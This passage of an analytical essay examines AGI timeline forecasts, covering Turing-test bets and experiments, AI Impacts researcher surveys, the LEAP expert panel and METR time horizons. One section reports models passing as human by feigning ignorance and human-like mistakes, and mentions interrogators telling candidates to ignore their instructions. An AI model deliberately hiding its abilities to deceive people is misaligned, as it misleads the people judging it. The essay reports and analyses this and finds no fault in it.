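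| Metaculus's general AI question | 2 hours | Told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine | Text, images, audio | No figure | None of its own |
| Barnett's later question | At least 2 hours | Experts on AI and its failures | Any that allow natural language | Half of the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the human participants | Median May 2029 |

Barnett's test has tougher judges than the bet but a lower pass mark. If everyone involved had been an expert, the computer in the invented result would have passed Barnett's test, because two of the three judges rated it more human than one of the three foils.

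Forecasters nevertheless consider the bet much easier. The 85% comes from 525 forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The later question had 175 forecasters, whose quartiles were November 2026 and October 2033, which puts the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at roughly 55%. The judges' expertise could explain much of the gap. Scheduling could too, because the bet provides for a final session in 2029, while nobody is obliged to run Barnett's test. But 85% is high for a test that an indistinguishable machine would pass in only 56% of single trials. If forecasters have worked through the scoring, they must be expecting lenient rules, repeated attempts or a machine that seems more human than the foils.

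Traders on Manifold were less confident. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. *AGI When?*, a larger Manifold market on any high-quality adversarial Turing test, gave an expected year of 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 by May 2026. AI did not get worse in those five months, so the change probably reflects trading more than technology. The median for Barnett's question on Metaculus has been steadier. It was February 2029 in the February 2025 listing and moved by only three months over the next eight months.

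### What the experiments found

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen had each interrogator exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decide which was the person. The players, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, played 1,023 games. None were recruited for expertise. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

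Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the prompt contained only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that the models were human, GPT-4.5's share fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%.

Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of exactly 15 minutes with new online participants. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% and LLaMa won 56%. LLaMa gives the cleanest comparison with the five-minute games, because the model, the persona and the source of participants stayed the same. It had won 65% among online participants in those games. The nine-point drop is small enough to be chance, but ELIZA's share also fell, from 27% to 17%, so extra time may help the interrogators a little.

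A test with no time limit had the opposite result. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as possible, including the original game with a man and a woman. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. In the game with a man and a woman, they correctly identified the two in only 16 of 37.

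Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and prompted it to write formally in answers of up to two sentences. GPT-4o, a later model, won only 21% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games without a persona, so the model and the prompt could account for most of the difference. Longer games did not produce more correct answers in Temtsin and colleagues' data, but this is weak evidence about the effect of time because interrogators stopped when they felt sure.

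In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training data and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce. Many judges trusted colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. In the 23 rounds where they explicitly did so, they were right twice and wrong 15 times.

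These results mostly count against Kapor's argument. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, perhaps because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Finnish judges who looked for signs of a body and physical surroundings did no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen describe the best evidence for Kapor's side, an earlier test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. The climbers had first-hand experience of both, as a well-chosen judge in the bet might.

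### From minutes to hours

The five-minute conversations had a median of eight messages, so an interrogator typically sent each candidate about four. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would have about 176 messages, 88 of them from the judge. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of revealing the machine, it would go undetected through four answers 92% of the time and through 88 answers only 17% of the time.

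In practice, a model's mistakes are not independent, and a model without a noticeable weakness could last for any number of questions. A longer test gives the judge more time to exploit a weakness and to check whether the life story told in the last half hour matches the one told in the first. The Finnish games were long, but judges asked a median of five questions, which left little opportunity for either. Even two hours is a compromise. *The Turing Test* imagines a pen pal who writes for a lifetime without anyone suspecting a machine.

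Using expert judges could matter as much as allowing more time. In Jones and Bergen's games, people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. But interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the candidate to ignore its instructions, though Jones and Bergen caution that these interrogators may have been more skilful. In Finland, too, judges did best when they relied on what they knew of language models' limits, which they did in only 24 of 178 rounds. Experts would presumably use such methods from the start, and a developer preparing for expert judges would train the model to resist these methods. Jones and Bergen leave tests with experts, and tests of an hour or more, to future work.

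### Passing by seeming less capable

A machine that answers truthfully and as well as it can should fail all of these tests. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of complicated sums, which a computer does too quickly and accurately to pass as human. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games came from interrogators who noticed that a candidate didn't know something. *Peeking Behind the Screen* argues that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human could pass, which would make the test useless as a measure of general intelligence in machines. If so, AGI could exist for years before any system passes, and developers might never try to build one that does.

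The experiments support part of this objection. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with and without the persona, but it passed only with it. Benjamin Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by displaying their knowledge.

But a short prompt was enough to produce those mistakes. In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT wrote its own prompt, which allowed it to forget details and told it not to understand everything too quickly. A capable system can therefore pretend to be slow and ignorant fairly easily, at least in conversations of this length, so the need to pretend should not delay a pass by many years once somebody tries.

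A more serious problem is whether anyone will run the tests. The bet provides for one in 2029. Anyone can download LLaMa and give it a persona without asking Meta, but Barnett's question and Metaculus's harder one still depend on someone choosing to organise hours of interviews, and Barnett's also requires a supply of experts.

Kurzweil would reply that a machine still can't pass a good test without general ability. Short tests give this little support. ELIZA has no general ability but won nearly a quarter of its games, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that models routinely pass in casual settings and that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

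The reply is more convincing for a long test with expert judges. *The flawed Turing test* warns that the first machines to pass will be systems built for the purpose, but such a system would still have to handle whatever the judges thought of. In two hours a judge could teach each candidate an invented board game, play it, change a rule halfway through and ask how the change affected the strategy, and a persona with slang and typing errors would not help a machine with those tasks.

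Passing such a test would therefore be good evidence of broad conversational ability, but failing it would only be weak evidence that the computer lacks that ability. If Kapor wins at the end of 2029, the transcripts will matter more than the result, because the judges may have identified the computer from an answer that was too good for a human.

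## Surveys of AI researchers: every task or every occupation

Each researcher who takes a survey reads a definition, decides alone what it means and enters three numbers, whereas Metaculus has administrators to rule on its criteria and a Turing test has judges. The forecasts can depend heavily on how researchers read the definition. The AI Impacts surveys randomly assigned researchers to one of two very similar definitions, and in 2023 the two groups' dates were 69 years apart.

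### Who answered

AI Impacts has published three rounds of its survey. In 2016 it wrote to people who had published the year before at two leading machine-learning conferences, now called NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working addresses.

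AI Impacts offered $50 to everyone it invited to take its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), because more people had replied in a pilot when offered that amount. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong views about AI risk would have less effect on who took part.

The sample still wasn't fully representative. Grace and colleagues compared some respondents with some non-respondents and found that researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

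A bigger limitation is that most respondents, though they know a lot about AI, had not worked out a forecast beforehand and can't have thought for long while answering. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes.

The survey randomly assigned each researcher either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so no researcher gave both dates or claimed that the two events were 69 years apart.

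### Two definitions of the same thing?

The 2023 questions compare as follows:

| | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Full automation of labor (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Exception | Anything where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury | The same |
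| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Feasibility |
| Stated assumption | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions just before it | None about particular jobs | Dates for four named jobs and for one of the last jobs to be automated |
| Usable answers | 1,714 | 774 |

HLMI seems to imply FAOL, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts, stitches and supervises a team. If machines can do every one of those tasks better and more cheaply, nothing seems to remain of the surgeon's job.

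Workers are paid partly to notice what needs doing next, so a definition that covers "every task" presumably includes it. Someone could still argue that noticing this is not a task, and that a job is therefore more than the sum of its tasks, but they would need to explain why the step from every task to every occupation would take most of a century.

The researchers' answers went the other way in all three rounds:

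| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Some pages, including an appendix to Grace and colleagues' paper, give the 2016 FAOL forecast as 2138 instead of 2136. The early FAOL figures come from few people, 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so changes in them matter less than the fact that the gap never fell below 60 years.

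The change between 2022 and 2023 doesn't come from the additional conferences. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as those from the added ones, and the two groups' FAOL dates were about six years apart. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely cause.

### Testing the explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. They and others have suggested several explanations, and most can be roughly tested against the survey's other results.

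One possible explanation for the gap is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work and "task" does not. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint of their paper that they noticed this while testing the questions on people. But it doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, because respondents asked to name one of the last jobs to be automated mostly didn't name plumbers or electricians. The largest groups of answers were computer and mathematical occupations (91) and the sciences (77), so respondents seem to have thought that work like their own would be automated last. Healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39) came next. Healthcare includes surgeons, but no building or repair trade made the top five.

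The clause about disruption explains the gap even less well. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues normally, so the FAOL group might have allowed for wars and other catastrophes. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reruns the original calculation and gives more points on each curve, enough to work out how much catastrophe the FAOL group would have had to expect to produce the gap.

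If the two groups agreed completely about the technology, disruption would have to explain the whole gap between their curves. In 2037, the HLMI curve is at roughly 30% and the FAOL curve at 10%, so disruption would have to have prevented automation in about two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived. By 2110 the curves are at 80% and 50%, and the share falls to three-eighths. It would be odd to expect a catastrophe that probably stops AI within 14 years and then matters less over the following century. The median respondent also gave only a 5% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. That is a different question, but the answer doesn't suggest that respondents take the collapse of science for granted.

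The earlier questions about specific jobs are a better candidate. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Full automation arrives when the last job becomes automatable, so anyone who had just dated what they took to be the last job had in effect already answered the FAOL question.

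The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date (leaving out extreme answers) moved as follows:

| Event | Moved earlier by |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | No real change |
| Retail salesperson | 3 years |
| Surgeon | 6 years |
| HLMI | 12 years |
| AI researcher | 22 years |
| A job among the last to be automated | 32 years |
| FAOL | 38 years |

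FAOL moved roughly as far as the "last job" and much further than HLMI. The margins of error are wide, about 5 to 59 years for the last job and 13 to 62 for FAOL, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would ask some respondents the FAOL question without asking about any jobs first.

Even if the job questions caused the gap, the FAOL date may not be the distorted one. Answering a question about "every" task or occupation requires thinking of the hardest case, and the HLMI group wasn't prompted to do that. The 2023 results suggest that this group read "every task" loosely, because they put HLMI in 2047, before the automation of surgeons or AI researchers, even though the work of both consists of tasks. A respondent who pictured machines doing nearly everything could give 2047 without noticing the conflict.

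Misreading FAOL as requiring adoption can explain the gap only if respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility more often when the question mentioned labor. That is plausible, since "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy, but the survey can't measure whether this happened.

The survey also contains an indirect estimate, based on questions that mention neither every task nor every job. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. An area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This is probably too long, because most respondents said that progress had accelerated. But the estimate covers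 only research areas, and AI can reach human level in image recognition without reaching it in surgery. It gives the earlier date some support but doesn't show which question people understood better.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The forecasts also depended on how the question was framed. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years (the fixed-probabilities framing), but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities (the fixed-years framing).

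The answers before any curve-fitting show the same thing. According to Adamczewski, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap is larger for FAOL. Respondents asked for years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 10% within 50 years.

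The effect also appears for nearer, more concrete events. For the job of retail salesperson, the typical answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point earlier than that.

Part of the reason may be that people who see 10, 20 and 40 years in a row treat them as a scale, with the first as early and the last as late, and spread their probabilities to match. People who have to supply the years themselves may start from the present and adjust too little. Both habits would produce the observed difference.

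The form of the question moved the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the 13 years it moved between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 and 2023 results can still be compared, because AI Impacts used both forms in both rounds. In 2023, even the group that gave the later date expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the two groups combined in 2022. Comparisons with a survey that used only one form are much less reliable.

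### From individual answers to 2047

AI Impacts turns the answers into one date in three steps:

1. It takes the three points that each respondent gave, such as 10% by 5 years, 50% by 20 years and 90% by 50 years, and fits a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to them. The curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%.
2. For each future year, it takes the height of every respondent's curve and averages them.
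3. It reads off the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Take two invented researchers whose answers happen to fit gamma curves exactly:

| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years | 83.5% |
| Researcher B | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years | 16.5% |
| Average curve | 3 years | 26 years | 232 years | 50% |

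The survey's method would report 26 years. Averaging the two researchers' 50% answers would give 55 years instead.

The difference grows when someone gives a very late answer. If B's dates were all ten times later, with a 50% chance only after 1,000 years, the average of the two 50% answers would rise from 55 to 505 years. But the average curve would reach 50% after 49 years, because B's chance within the next few decades was already low and can't fall below zero. Averaging the curves therefore protects the survey from very late answers, which were a problem for Müller and Bostrom's means. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the plain average of the 50% answers for FAOL was about 784,000 years.

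Fitting the curves also introduces errors. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. But using curves that pass through all three points hardly changes the overall result, so the fitting doesn't explain why the dates differ.

Strong disagreement among respondents causes a more serious problem. Suppose one researcher is almost sure that full automation will come within 30 years, and another is almost sure that it will take more than 150. The average of their forecasts rises to about 50% by year 30 and stays there until year 150. It may cross 50% at any time in between, depending on small details of the two curves, and neither researcher believes the resulting date.

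For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found two large clusters of FAOL respondents, one with probabilities near zero and the other with probabilities near 100%. In the rerun of the original method, the average curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published date is 2116) and 80% only in 2843. On such a flat curve, a few researchers changing their minds can move the 50% date by decades. This helps to explain how the FAOL date could move 48 years in a single round while the 32 tasks common to both surveys moved one year earlier on average.

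Fitting and averaging the curves accounts for only part of the gap. Among people who gave years, the typical answers were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, which is already a difference of 50 years.

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. With the median curve instead of the average, the pooled answers give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski argues for pooling partly for consistency, since AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and partly because of how people use the results. Of 20 publications citing the 2023 survey that Adamczewski checked, seven reported at least one of the two dates. One gave both dates and six gave only HLMI. Readers who know the survey through such citations will think that AI researchers expect to be outperformed by 2047,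 and won't know that a third of respondents were asked a question that produced 2116.

Pooling makes that kind of selection harder, but it also hides the difference between the two groups' dates, which is the most informative thing about the survey. If one group misread its question, the pooled date combines that group's mistaken answers with the other group's forecasts. The two separate dates are more useful for comparing definitions, provided that people quote both.

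### Surveys with lower bars

Other surveys have asked researchers about less than every task. If respondents paid close attention to definitions, these should give clearly earlier dates.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020), in *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Unlike AI Impacts, they asked the same people about two thresholds. The median answers gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it would be able to do 99% of them.

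*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey. According to Grace and colleagues, it went to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, of whom 524 took part. The survey's definition of "human-level machine intelligence" required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them.

| Survey | Asked in | Bar | 50% date |
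|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | More than 90% of relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Every task | 2060 |

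Zhang and colleagues set a much lower bar than AI Impacts, since machines could fail at almost a tenth of tasks and need only beat the median worker at the rest. Yet their survey gave the same date as AI Impacts' 2022 survey did for every task, and its date was one year from the 2016 survey's. Respondents came from similar conferences, so differences between them probably don't explain why the lower bar didn't produce a much earlier date.

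Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, using the original every-task definition. The group's combined date was 2076, later than the new respondents' 2060, as one would expect from a stricter definition. But the group was small, and the shift in its own date, from 2062 in 2016 to 2076, could be due to chance.

A likely explanation is that people adjust for how demanding a definition is mainly when they can compare it with another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents saw both 90% and 99%, and giving both the same date would have looked foolish. People who see only "more than 90% of tasks" or only "every task" may imagine roughly the same thing, machines that can do what people do, and give a date for that. The AI Impacts respondents also saw only one definition each. If they had seen both, many would surely have noticed that FAOL should not come after HLMI.

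One can't convert a survey date for 90% of tasks into a date for 99% by adding 25 years, because respondents may not have been thinking about the remaining 10%. The term "HLMI" also doesn't have the same definition in every survey. A 2025 survey by the website AI Digest uses it for cognitive tasks only.

### Milestones that have already come due

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts.

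Earlier forecasts had a mixed record. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave the 2016 milestone forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Some of the forecasts were too optimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that AI could not yet do telephone banking as well as a human operator, which the 2016 respondents expected by 2022. It also reports that AI could transcribe accented speech in 2022, four years ahead of the forecast. By 2023, researchers had moved their forecasts later for 15 of the 18 tasks that can be compared with 2016, and earlier for three.

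Mathematics has since gone very differently. The survey's three hardest mathematical milestones were these:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | By 2033 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2045 | Largely reached |
| Solve a long-standing open problem from a list, without further human input | Not asked | 2050 | Reached in 2026 |

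In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. The model had more computing time than a contest would allow, but the milestone doesn't limit computing time.

A year later, OpenAI did almost exactly what the third milestone describes, about 24 years before the date the researchers had forecast. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them.

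The second milestone is less clear-cut because the system must choose its own theorems, whereas OpenAI's model worked from a list. But the need to choose a good question can hardly account for another 19 years.

In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. They put the open problem in 2050, three years after their date for HLMI, when they expected machines to be better than people at everything. They therefore saw research mathematics as one of the hardest tasks for AI, but AI could do it before 2027, the year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance. A researcher who held the 2023 views and has seen this happen should now give an earlier date for HLMI than 2047.

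How much earlier is harder to say, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including the one that takes longest to automate. The survey's forecast for wiring a new house was 2040, and a model that proves theorems won't bring that date forward unless it also speeds up robotics. Accuracy on near-term questions is also a weak guide to who is right about the long run. In the 2025 survey that limits HLMI to cognitive tasks, people who expected it by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

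The misses may matter more for FAOL. Researchers most often named computer and mathematical jobs among the last to be automated, and AI has advanced fastest in those jobs. A mathematician does more than solve the problems on a list, so the job isn't yet automatable in the survey's sense. But part of the case for a date as late as 2116 seems to have been that researchers' own work would resist automation for generations, and that now looks wrong. Defending 2116 now requires arguing that a different job will be last. The obvious candidates involve skilled manual work, but respondents to the same survey expected a surgeon's job to become automatable long before 2116.

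A newer round would show whether researchers have drawn these conclusions themselves. AI Impacts carried one out in 2024, but in April 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 results as the latest from a large expert survey. Opinion seems to have shifted on other questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one. The two questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and support for a slowdown is not a forecast. But researchers who expected machines to need until 2116 to do every job would have less reason to want development slowed or stopped soon.

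## Panels of experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts' respondents each spent about 15 minutes on its survey, and most had given the question little thought before. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same few hundred people questions every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives them written resolution criteria, and ties some of their pay to their accuracy.

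### Who sits on the panel

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

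The institute wanted experts whom a policymaker might consult. It approached highly cited authors, people with top-rated papers at the main AI conferences, contributors to leading models, think-tank staff, and people on *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. Twelve people from the *TIME* lists joined. Roughly 7% of the about 4,000 people on the institute's own lists completed a survey. Others joined on the recommendation of someone already invited.

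People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. The share who worked at top AI labs fell from 18% of those invited to 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how interesting a person finds the subject.

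Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and superforecasters spent 90. The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, with economists not notably more sceptical than lab employees. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Each wave has its own subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, covers a wave on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline. Some questions recur, and in April and May 2026 panelists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, the change can't come from new forecasters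 replacing old ones, as it can on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier AGI date to compare with the one from that wave, so the panel doesn't yet show a trend in AGI dates.

### Six conditions for AGI

In the same wave, panelists gave the probability that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happens. The definition is easiest to grasp through systems that would fail it:

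| Condition | A system that would fail |
|---|---|
| It is commercially available | One that a lab uses only internally |
| It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by the standards of 2025 | One as good as an average lawyer |
| It does so in every mainly non-physical occupation | One that beats all of them except diplomats |
| It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each | One that handles 85% of a translator's tasks |
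| Running it costs at most five times the equivalent human labor | One that charges $600 for work a person does for $100 |
| More than half of the panel agree that it exists | One that convinces 40% of them |

Fixing the human standard at 2025 keeps it from rising as professionals who work with AI get better at their jobs. Without a fixed year, an AI system would have to outperform people who were using earlier AI systems.

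The word "every" pushes the date back the most. Software could outperform nine-tenths of accountants, programmers and analysts for a decade, and the event still would not have happened if the software fell short in one other profession. The 90% threshold pulls the date forward, because the system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. That tenth could well include the tasks people are mainly hired to do, so a system could qualify as AGI without being able to take over any job completely. The cost limit is also looser than that of AI Impacts, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

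A footnote to the institute's post describes the event differently, as the first year in which commercially available AI beats the best humans at the great majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best humans is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote omits the cost limit, the panel's vote and the requirement that the system succeed in every occupation, all of which make the main text's event harder to reach. The post doesn't reconcile the two versions. The main text's version has the numbers and detail of a real forecasting question, while the footnote looks more like a loose summary. If panelists did answer the footnote's version, their dates are for a different event, and it is hard to say whether that event is easier to reach.

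### Eight-hour tasks by 2030, AGI by 2050

Experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance but a median date of 2047.

No one can check those dates for a long time, but the same wave included a question that the panelists can check soon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times human experts on software tasks and estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If a model has an 80% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed on 80% of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

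| | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | First 80% horizon of eight hours | AGI, if before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2047 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | |

The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours. Panelists had expected the longest horizon to reach about that length by December.

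The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but they said 2030. Either they expected progress to slow sharply right after 2026, or they thought about the two questions separately. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 is closer to what their own short-term forecast implies.

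Measured progress has been faster than either group expected. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The horizon doubled almost three times in the nine months between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, although this comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, estimates that the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Even at that slower rate, it would grow from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours by early 2027, well ahead of both medians.

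Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from five, and the forecast already looked much too low. But the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to separate the best models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

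An eight-hour horizon is still far short of the panel's definition of AGI. METR gives several reasons. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no such score. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the task, more like freelancers on their first day than employees who know the project.

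METR's November tests included some less clearly defined tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both are non-physical tasks that people are paid to do, so they count towards the panel's definition.

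The 20 years between the experts' two dates therefore cover everything that METR's tasks leave out. If AI can do long software tasks earlier than expected, how far a panelist should move the AGI date depends on what they think fills those years. Someone who expects delays from messy work, high costs and unconvinced colleagues might move it by only the roughly three years that the benchmark forecast was off. Someone who extrapolated from the general pace of AI progress and got that pace badly wrong should move it much further.

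### Asking when Nick Bostrom will say so

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute had already used a test for AGI that depends on human judgment. For four months, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast long-term risks, first alone and then in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. For AGI, they estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2012–2013 survey, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

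Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares those forecasts with two others from the same project. One was a date for "advanced AI", meaning a single system that passes four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems and Montezuma's Revenge. The other came from a post-tournament survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would.

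| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| One system passes the four tests (median date) | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI as a full substitute for labor by 2070 | 13% | 25% |

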